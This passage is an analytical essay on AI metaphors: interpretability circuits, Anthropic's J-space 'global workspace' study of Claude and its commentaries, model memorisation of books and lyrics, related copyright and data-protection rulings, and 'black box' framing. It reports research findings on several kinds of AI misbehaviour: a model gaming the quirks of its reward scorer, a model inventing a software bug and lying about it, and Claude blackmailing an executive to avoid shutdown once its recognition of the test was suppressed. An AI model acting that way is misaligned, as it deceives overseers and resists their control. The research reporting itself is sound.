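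Suppressing features can change a model's answer even when they were not its main cause, as a case from Lindsey and colleagues shows. Anthropic had trained a model to cater to certain quirks of the program that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for these quirks changed the answer to "vegetables", although the graph showed that features active in ordinary recipes had contributed more to "Chocolate". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose chocolate gets 5 points from the recipe features and 1 from the quirk features, while vegetables get 5.5. Removing the 1 point is enough to make vegetables the answer.

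The best defence of the circuit metaphor is that the search for a small circuit can fail. If all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had contributed equally to choosing the name, keeping 26 of them would not have preserved 87 per cent of the gap. On those templates, the attention heads' contribution came largely from a small subset of them. The evidence for larger models is less encouraging. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that faithfully describing what happens even in simple contexts would apparently need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

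### When is a circuit a real part of the model?

Philosophers of science have a detailed account of what it takes to explain something by its parts, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. On this account, a mechanism consists of things and their activities, organised so that together they produce or maintain some phenomenon. To explain the phenomenon, researchers have to describe what each component does and how the components fit together, not just list the ones that are active during a task. Such a description would show how someone could change the result.

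The three main types of head in the circuit for names do well by this standard. They have distinct activities, they work in a definite order, and interfering with one stage changes the next in the expected way. The backup heads are a harder case because they do not normally move the name to the output. Whether to include them in the circuit depends on whether we want to explain how the model normally answers or how it would answer after damage. Part of the dispute about completeness comes from confusing these two questions.

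Williams and colleagues also reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding that only one of these is real. They can treat a neuron's firing as a single event in one explanation and break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Similarly, explanations of a network in terms of attention heads and in terms of features could both be right. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

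This weakens the hope of a single finished diagram, but some researchers still want something close to one. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Neel Nanda's pragmatic approach, which accepts partial understanding if it is useful, with Leo Gao's ambition to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* instead suggests a division of labour in which interpretability covers the biology of networks and a mathematical theory of training covers their physics, describing overall regularities without tracing every part.

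Researchers can accept several levels of explanation and still reject some explanations. Two accounts of the same attention heads may predict different answers when a researcher changes what one head passes to another. Researchers can make that change to test which prediction, if either, is right.

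## Do models have a workspace, thoughts or emotions that can be read?

Researchers who trace circuits compare a network to a machine or an organism. Others borrow terms from psychology and describe a model's activations as thoughts. In the most ambitious recent example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Anthropic's Claude models have a counterpart to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists attribute to the brain.

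The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. On this theory, the brain has many specialised processes, such as recognising faces or keeping balance, which run in parallel and without awareness. A person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The workspace is small, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version of the theory based on neurons. They predict that information enters the workspace suddenly, and either fully or not at all, which they call "ignition".

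### How the Jacobian lens works

People can usually put a conscious thought into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose an activation at some layer has two entries. We raise one entry very slightly and measure how fast the score for the word "spider" changes, then do the same for the other entry. We repeat this on a different text and average the results:

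| Text | Effect of entry 1 on "spider" | Effect of entry 2 on "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 1 | −5 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The averages make up the J-lens vector for "spider", (2, 0). Entry 2 has a large effect in both texts, but its direction depends on the context, so the effects average to 0. To read a new activation, such as (1.5, 4), we take its dot product with this vector, which gives "spider" a score of 3. We do the same for every other word in the vocabulary and rank the words by score. The highest-ranked words are those that the activation generally disposes the model to say.

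The real lens averages over 1,000 texts and computes all the effects at once:

scores = W × norm(J × h),

where h is the activation, J is the average effect of that layer on the final vector, norm is a rescaling step, and W contains the numbers the model uses to score each word. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the last one.

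The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, each with a positive strength. It resembles the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that every entry already has a word attached. Researchers can split any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in activations. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) rightly warns against picturing "a hidden room" in the network, because the units that carry the J-space part also carry everything else.

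### Planted thoughts and swapped spiders

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked what it was about. When they added the vector for "lightning" while the model processed the question, it reported a thought about lightning without having used the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, the model named the planted one in most trials.

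This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen these vectors for their tendency to make the model say certain words. A stricter test compared the J-space part of the model's representation of a concept with the rest of that representation. The researchers had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, while they swapped its choice for another. Swapping only the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5 per cent, although it held about 93 per cent of the variation.

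The best evidence comes from questions with an unspoken middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the model's top answer changed to match the swap 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the number, as it should if the model identifies the animal first. This suggests that the swaps didn't work only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8".

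A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, which the model may represent differently.

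### What survives without the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 still produced fluent text and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematical problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

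A more precise experiment used passages in Spanish. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the language was French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Tests of character counts, which Claude uses to decide where to break a line, had similar results. No numbers appeared in the lens while the model was only breaking lines, but they did when the researchers asked for the count, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65.

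Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic, by analogy with what people do without deliberate thought. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined in a language model as independent of the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive by definition, and the result would no longer support the analogy. The Spanish experiment avoids this problem because the theory predicts in advance which answers should change. The researchers accept that they can't yet make such a prediction for most other tasks.

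### What did the neuroscientists accept?

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache accept most of the parallels between the J-space and a global workspace: the model can report what is in the J-space, its capacity is limited, many parts of the network read from it, and flexible reasoning depends on it while routine processing does not. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research.

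They also list important differences. Brain activity circulates in loops that can sustain a thought, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. It can partly make up for this by writing tokens and reading them back. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. The J-space's 25 active concepts also seemed too many, since people can hold only three or four items in mind, but later analyses suggested that many of the 25 are facets of the same idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and one or two at any one layer.

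Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting tests that scientists use to study consciousness in people, and Anthropic ran versions of several of them while the commentary was still in draft:

| Proposed test | Result in Claude |
|---|---|
| Give ambiguous input and look for a sudden switch to one reading | A blend of two country names stayed blended in early layers, then switched to one or the other about a third of the way through |
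| Give two mental tasks at once | Holding a concept in mind made silent arithmetic moderately worse |
| Make the last word of a sequence depend on the first, with other words in between | In preliminary results, removing the J-space harmed predictions across long gaps but not between adjacent words |
| Hint at a concept, then ask for a different one | Removing the concept from early J-space layers made the model about five times as likely to name it by mistake |
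| Test whether it can follow a pattern that runs through a whole sequence | None reported |

These results support the comparison, but the sudden switch is weaker evidence than it looks. The activation as a whole switched almost as quickly as the J-space, so the sudden switch may be a general property of the middle layers.

Another commentary, by Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguishes three claims. The weakest, for which they find the evidence strong, is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single connected system, because the J-lens selects vectors with large effects on later output, and such vectors could influence many parts of the network for unrelated reasons. The strongest claim is that this system connects specialised modules, as the original theory requires.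 Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of such modules.

### A gate or a gathering?

In a third commentary, Nanda reports an attempt to repeat the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. Swapping vectors had a weak effect on what the model reported, and an experiment on words in different languages replicated well. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because of an error or because the model is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the test did not show that Qwen used a middle step. Nanda still accepts that Claude stores intermediate results in this way, but suspects that some finer details won't hold for other models.

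The word "workspace" also suggests that a gate controls what gets in. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) tested this on the same Qwen model. The model read a passage and then received one of several instructions. Some required it to identify the passage's language, and one did not. For a gate to control access to the language, information about it would already have to be present at the position where the answer begins, in a form that later layers could use.

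Mazaheri copied activations at that position from runs on passages in other languages, and measured how strongly the new language appeared in the lens a few layers later. Copying at layer 39 of 64 had at least 17 times as much effect as at any layer below the middle of the network. Most of this effect came from attention, and none of the MLP layers tested in that region added to it. The peak effect was much smaller when the task did not require the language. The model seems to gather the information from elsewhere when the task requires it. This fits the description of attention as routing better than the idea of a gate, although a gate could still control the gathering.

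Engineers are already building systems based on the idea of a gate. Mazaheri cites a controller that writes information into a model's later layers when its next-word prediction is uncertain. Such a controller may be useful, but Mazaheri's results give no reason to think it copies something transformers already do.

### When the name does the work

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a procedure "understand" may start to believe that it understands, and so may everyone who reads the code. He suggested giving the procedure a meaningless name and seeing whether its workings alone would still convince anyone that it understands. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that experts who describe AI systems in mental terms can assume the understanding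 or agency that is in dispute.

The J-space passes part of McDermott's test, because it already has a fairly meaningless name. We can also describe it without mentioning minds, as a small set of directions, each linked to a word, that has a large effect on reports and multi-step answers and little effect on many simpler tasks. Nanda thinks we could have expected something like this without any theory of the brain, because a model that computes in steps has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and a common format lets many circuits use them. He calls this a "cognitive space" or "working memory", and doesn't take a view on the comparison with a global workspace.

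The best reply to McDermott is that the "workspace" metaphor led to predictions that could fail, and the prediction of a gate did fail its first test. Nanda's argument gives a reason to look for intermediate results, but no obvious reason to blend two country names or ask a model to avoid a word it has just inferred. Dehaene and Naccache proposed such tests because of their theory, so the choice of metaphor did affect which experiments researchers ran.

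The comparison also led to a training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when asked to pause mid-task. On a test of whether it would admit to having faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 (1 is the worst), although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. Nanda found the technique impressive but thinks other theories could also have suggested it.

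This reply defends only the functions that researchers tested. It doesn't justify other words that come with the comparison, such as "mind" or "feeling".

### What does "mind reading" read?

The lens produces a ranked list of words and parts of words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. Yet Martindale (2026) is headlined *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, and Dehaene and Naccache use the phrase "mind reading", in quotation marks.

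The lists can still reveal things that the output does not. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then suppressed a group of words related to testing. The model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 180 runs, up from none, and the share of runs in which it described the scenario as a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. They conclude that recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour. Nanda suggests that the change may have partly just stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that what it writes affects what it does next.

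A word's high position on the list is also a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. Mazaheri found three components that changed the lens reading by nearly the same amount but differed more than sevenfold in their effect on the answer. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious may still have missed a problem, since a well-practised bad habit might bypass the J-space, as writing in Spanish does. Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that researchers then check in other ways.

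### Emotion vectors

Researchers have also found directions, often called emotion vectors, that represent emotions. Gurnee and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which found that the same directions encode an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or Claude. An active fear vector is therefore not evidence that the model is afraid, because the model could equally be processing a sentence about someone else's fear. The same caution applies to the word "panic", which the lens showed when Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to find a software bug and was deciding to invent one.

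Even if the emotion belongs to Claude's own character, representing it may not involve feeling it. Butlin and colleagues point out that thinking of something as bad does not itself feel bad, and that many accounts of human emotion treat the body as essential. They think an important question for further research is whether models have states that feel good or bad.

### Access is not experience

In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can freely use it to reason, control its actions and make reports. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in some state. The experiments on the J-space are about access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience.

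In one of their experiments, removing part of the J-space made Claude describe its own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. Its description of a person who had just opened a letter from someone they had not heard from in years changed in the same way. The J-space evidently helps the model write about experience, whether the subject is itself or a person, but this doesn't show that the model has experiences.

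Experts disagree about how much we can infer about experience from access. Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent gap between them to disappear as scientists explain conscious processing in more detail. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain, partly because experience may require a living body or some other condition that theories based on humans take for granted. They still consider the study the most significant evidence this kind of research has produced for consciousness in language models, and think it should modestly raise our estimate of the probability that models have experiences.

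Some press coverage blurred the distinction. In *AI开始有意识了吗？* ("Has AI started to become conscious?"), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) wrote that Claude could carry out "conscious" reasoning, and explained only near the end that this did not mean the model had feelings. In *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, Tahir (2026) wrote that the workspace lets models "ponder" concepts.

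This vocabulary comes from researchers as well as journalists. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude as having words "on its mind" and the findings as being about "how Claude's mind works". It also states that the experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences. Its main term for what the J-space supports is "conscious access", which is common in neuroscience but which other readers could easily take as a claim about experience. Butlin and colleagues note that researchers also call this "cognitive access", a term that does not mention consciousness.

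## Does a model contain copies of what it was trained on?

Authors and artists who sue AI companies often describe a model as an archive of compressed copies, or as a machine that makes collages from other people's work. The companies reply that a model learns patterns, as a reader does, and keeps none of the works. The choice of metaphor matters because copying a protected work generally requires permission, while learning from one does not. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. If a court decides that a model is itself an infringing copy, it could order the model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs.

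Both sides' comparisons have problems. A generated picture can look like a collage, but GenLaw's *Metaphors*, part of a glossary for lawyers and computer scientists, points out that nobody selected and arranged the pieces. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, an expert for the authors compared training to compressing a giant file into a ZIP file. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, accepts that "compression" is technically accurate, because a model is a compact representation of its training data. But an MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song and leaves each one listenable, whereas a model may keep one book almost whole and nearly nothing of the next. Comparing a model to a reader understates how much the model can retain, since hardly any reader can recite a 300-page novel.

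### What counts as memorisation?

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a model as having memorised a piece of training data if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece can be reconstructed from the model. Regurgitation is when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is when the user set out to obtain one. Memorisation is a property of the weights, so it exists before anyone types a prompt.

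They compare this with Google Books, which holds complete scans but shows only snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten. If Google Books were a model, it would have memorised the withheld pages without ever regurgitating them.

Much of what models produce is not memorised in this sense. An image generator that draws Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford is combining things it has learned, because no such picture existed for it to copy. (The drawing may still raise a copyright question about the character.) But when researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a grainy version of a photograph from its training data.

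The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains the articles people get out of it. He wrote that one could find today's *New York Times* in a toothpick, given precise enough measurements and the right code. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that all the information in the toothpick example comes from the instructions. A program that repeats its input will return any article typed into it without having memorised anything. But if someone types the start of an article and a model continues it with hundreds of words that were not in the prompt, those words must come from the weights.

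Lemley and Cooper regret the term "memorization" because it sounds like a metaphor about a student preparing for an exam, and they insist it is only technical shorthand. A judge may still take the word in its everyday sense, as with "hallucination".

### How much of a book comes out?

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

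That probability is the product of the probabilities of the passage's 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a 50 per cent chance, it will get all 50 right about once in a quadrillion attempts. At 90 per cent per token, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 60 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if the chance was at least 0.1 per cent. When they tested books published after the models' training, only text that is widely repeated elsewhere, such as famous quotations and copyright notices, passed this threshold.

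The table compares the first *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who is suing Meta. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | Share extractable with at least a 1% chance | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
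| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Prompted with only the opening words, Llama 3.1 70B generated almost the entire *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers supplied the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped.

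An average hides all this. For passages chosen at random from the whole collection of books, Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was only about 0.6 per cent. Defendants cite low rates like this to argue that memorisation is a rare bug, even though the same model had memorised all of *1984*. But most models had memorised hardly anything of most books, which is a serious problem for the archive comparison. It is also a problem for class actions, in which authors sue as a group, because how much a model memorised of one author's book is little guide to how much it memorised of another's.

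Popular books are more likely to be memorised, probably because the internet repeats so much of them, but the amount memorised also varies between models. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies had memorised 4 and 6 per cent. The figures also depend on the length of the prompts. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the extractable share rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts, so a low score doesn't prove that the text is missing from the model.

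In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models and recovered between 4.0 and 95.8 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book. Most of their experiments on other books yielded 10 per cent or less.

### Two rulings a week apart

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies.

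In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. That left a claim of secondary infringement, under a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". According to the law firm CMS, the High Court accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" covered by this rule, but found that Stable Diffusion did not embody any infringing copies.

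The judge, Joanna Smith, wrote that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt", in a passage that the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes. According to the judgment, the training data took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of roughly 64,000 to one. The weights are therefore too small to hold all the pictures, but they could hold copies of some. At 100 kilobytes each, about 34,000 pictures would fit into 3.44 gigabytes.

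The Munich case was about the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would return them in response to very simple requests, such as one for the words of a named song. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court considered them too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by coincidence. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that OpenAI wanted GEMA to identify specific data inside the model. The court held that this was unnecessary and that lyrics fixed in the weights only as probability values are still reproductions.

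The arithmetic for books shows how a model can store a text as probabilities. If someone supplies the right opening and the correct next word always has a probability close to 100 per cent, the weights determine the text almost as firmly as a file does. The court was also reasonable not to require anyone to locate the text within the model, since a model can spread what it stores over many neurons.

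### Did the metaphor decide these cases?

The two courts described the weights differently, but the cases also differ in several other ways that could explain the results.

| | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Image generator | Language model |
| Claim about the model | It was an infringing copy brought into the UK | Its weights and outputs reproduced the works |
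| Main evidence about the weights | Expert testimony | Lyrics in the outputs, and research papers |
| Finding | No copies stored | Lyrics reproduced in the weights |

The statutes probably explain little of the difference. The European directive behind the German rules covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and English copyright law also covers storing a work electronically in any medium.

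The evidence and the arguments explain more than how the judges pictured the model. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that the courts used different kinds of evidence about the technology. Getty also had less reason to look for stored photographs, because it argued that a model could be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, as long as making it had involved copying. The judge called this theory "entirely misconceived". A judge who pictured the model as an archive could also have rejected the theory if nobody had shown that the archive contained a Getty photograph.

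But the judge also wrote that the weights had "never contained or stored an infringing copy", which is a stronger claim than saying Getty had failed to prove that they did. The photograph of Ann Graham Lotz shows that at least one version of Stable Diffusion had memorised some pictures. Getty also won a narrow trade mark claim because some outputs reproduced its watermarks. A watermark is not a photograph, and the same one appears many times in the training data, but these outputs do show that the weights can retain something quite specific. "Learnt patterns" fairly describes most of what the model keeps, but the phrase makes the exceptions easy to overlook.

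In the Munich case, the outputs were strong evidence of copying, regardless of what the judges compared the model to. The comparison mattered more for their further finding that the weights contained the lyrics even when nobody was asking for them.

The word "patterns" also helps define an exception in EU copyright law. The exception lets people copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not opted out. The directive defines such mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". A model fits this definition well if it contains only patterns, but not if it keeps the works themselves. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich court considered the exception so clearly inapplicable to the memorised lyrics that it saw no need to consult the EU's Court of Justice.

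Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Later that month, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Neither appeal appears to have been decided by early December 2026.

### What will the EU's highest court decide?

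The Munich court expected the Court of Justice to clarify the law in another case, *Like Company v Google*, but it may not do so. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reuses its news articles. Szpunar (2026), the court's adviser, published his non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* on 3 November 2026. He considers the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He still discusses them and concludes that training involves acts of reproduction, but warns that some of his views are provisional.

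Szpunar's main advice is about articles that the chatbot finds on the web while answering a question. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that giving an answer that lets people skip the article, or collecting text from behind a paywall, may infringe publishers' rights, but that facts remain free to use. The text of these articles is in the chatbot's input, so it doesn't matter whether the weights are more like an archive or a reader's memory. The judges were still deliberating after the opinion, according to the Digital Policy Alert. If they follow Szpunar, they can decide the case without ruling on what the weights contain.

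### Readers and schoolchildren

American courts have mostly treated training as a question of fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the use is transformative, with a new purpose or character, and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California ruled within two days of each other on the use of books to train models. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026) compares the metaphors they used. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the authors' own lawyer compared training a model to training a person to read and write, and argued that authors should be able to prevent it. Judge Alsup accepted the comparison but reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that nobody has to pay each time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing. He described Anthropic's models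 as "like any reader aspiring to be a writer", and likened the authors' fear of a flood of competing books to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well".

In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Chhabria called the comparison between training a model and teaching a child to write an "inapt analogy", because a child who learns to write cannot enable everyone else to produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

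This is about as close as real courts come to the experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus, because two judges applied the same law to similar claims and only one accepted the comparison. Both found the training transformative and ruled for the company on training, so neither result depended on seeing the model as a reader. They disagreed about whether competition from new, non-infringing works counted as market harm. Alsup held that it did not, while Chhabria held that it did but ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved such harm. The comparison to schoolchildren may have influenced Alsup on this point, though he also argued that copyright law is not meant to protect authors from competition.

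The comparison doesn't consistently favour one side, either. A group of law professors who supported the authors in *Kadrey* argued that if training resembles human learning, it has the same purpose as ordinary reading and is not transformative. They added that wanting to learn from a book has never, by itself, given people a fair use defence for copying it.

Smit objects that Alsup's argument works only if "training is learning" is literally true. That standard seems too strict, because an analogy can support a legal conclusion if the two things are alike in the ways that matter legally. Chhabria's objection is better because it identifies a known difference in what Hesse would call an essential feature, the scale of the competition.

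Neither judge had to decide whether a model contains copies, because neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. *Bartz* ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, mainly over books that Anthropic had downloaded illegally, so no appeals court will rule in that case on whether models resemble readers.

### A copy that may or may not appear

According to Lemley and Cooper, copyright law has never had to address whether something that only might reproduce a work is a copy. A model may produce a given passage nearly every time, once in a thousand attempts, or never.

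The American copyright statute defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that this definition is functional, so a film on a disc and the same film in a different format on a computer drive are both copies. They conclude that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply a narrower test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*.

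On this view, both sides' metaphors are wrong because each implies a single answer for every work in the training data. Cooper and colleagues criticise the plaintiffs for calling models giant copy machines and the companies for saying that models contain only "statistical correlations". A model learns statistical relationships, but some are so specific that they amount to the text of a book.

The functional test could also reconcile the two European rulings, since the lyrics appeared on request and Getty's remaining claim did not depend on anyone extracting its photographs. But courts would have to decide what "straightforward" means. A model might count as containing *Beloved* when tested with prompts of 800 tokens but not with prompts of 50. Courts would also have to decide whether to test the bare model or the finished product, because a company can make extraction harder by adding a filter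 that blocks memorised text, without changing the weights.

Developers who publish their weights cannot rely on such filters, because users can run the model without them. Each download could count as distributing another copy. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. Lemley and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying and suggest changes to the law. Lemley discloses that he represented defendants in some of these cases, including *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, but had no clients as of July 2026. Sag similarly argues that fair use should depend on the memorised text that reaches users, not on memorisation in the abstract.

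### Do the weights contain personal data?

European data protection law raises a similar question because it gives people rights over their personal data, including a right to have it erased in some circumstances. In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data. It reasoned that training breaks texts into tokens and keeps only mathematical relationships between them, so nothing in the weights refers to an identifiable person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model.

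This is the "patterns" argument again, and its point about tokens would also rule out personal data in an ordinary text file. Such a file stores only characters, none of which identifies anyone alone, yet it can contain somebody's address. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that researchers are trying to remove such details from trained models, which would make little sense if the details were not there. Hamburg's better argument is that extracting personal data may take so much effort that the law can disregard the possibility, but the effort required depends on the model and has to be tested.

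The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took this approach in an opinion of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators should judge each model case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary queries, given the means people are reasonably likely to use.

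This resembles the test that Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright, but personal data is harder to test for. A model can link a person to a birthplace without having memorised any sentence about them, so the finding that most books are barely memorised offers little reassurance about personal data. A correct answer is also weaker evidence, because a model will guess someone's birth month correctly about one time in twelve, whereas it is extremely unlikely to produce 50 tokens of a novel by chance.

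The two views lead to different remedies. If only the outputs matter, a company can respond to a complaint by blocking certain answers. If the weights contain personal data, someone may be entitled to have that data removed from the weights, and the methods for editing individual facts are not reliable enough to guarantee that.

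## What do "black box" and "MRI for AI" lead policymakers to expect?

Judges in the copyright cases could rely largely on a model's outputs, but officials who worry about dangerous behaviour also want to know what goes on inside it. Two popular metaphors give them opposite impressions of how much anyone can find out. A "black box" is a device that people can observe only through its inputs and outputs. "MRI for AI" is a hoped-for scanner that would show a model's internal workings, ideally before the model did any harm.

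### Three kinds of black box

People use "black box" for different kinds of program that need different remedies. Suppose a bank rejects a loan application using a program that people call a black box. The program may be a list of three rules that the bank keeps secret. It may add up the votes of 10,000 decision trees, each a series of simple tests on income and debts that anyone could follow, though nobody could keep track of all the trees. Or it may be a neural network whose weights anyone can download but whose intermediate numbers have no known meaning.

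| Why it is a black box | Remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps it secret | Disclosure | Nobody can make sense of what the owner discloses |
| It has too many steps to follow | A simpler model | The simpler model does the job worse |
| Nobody knows what its internal numbers represent | Research | The research fails or takes too long |

Maas's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists "black box" among the metaphors for what AI is, next to "organism" and "brain". That classification fits only if the opacity is a property of the model itself. "Black box" can also mean that the owner keeps the model secret or that researchers don't yet understand it, and either of these could change while the model stays the same.

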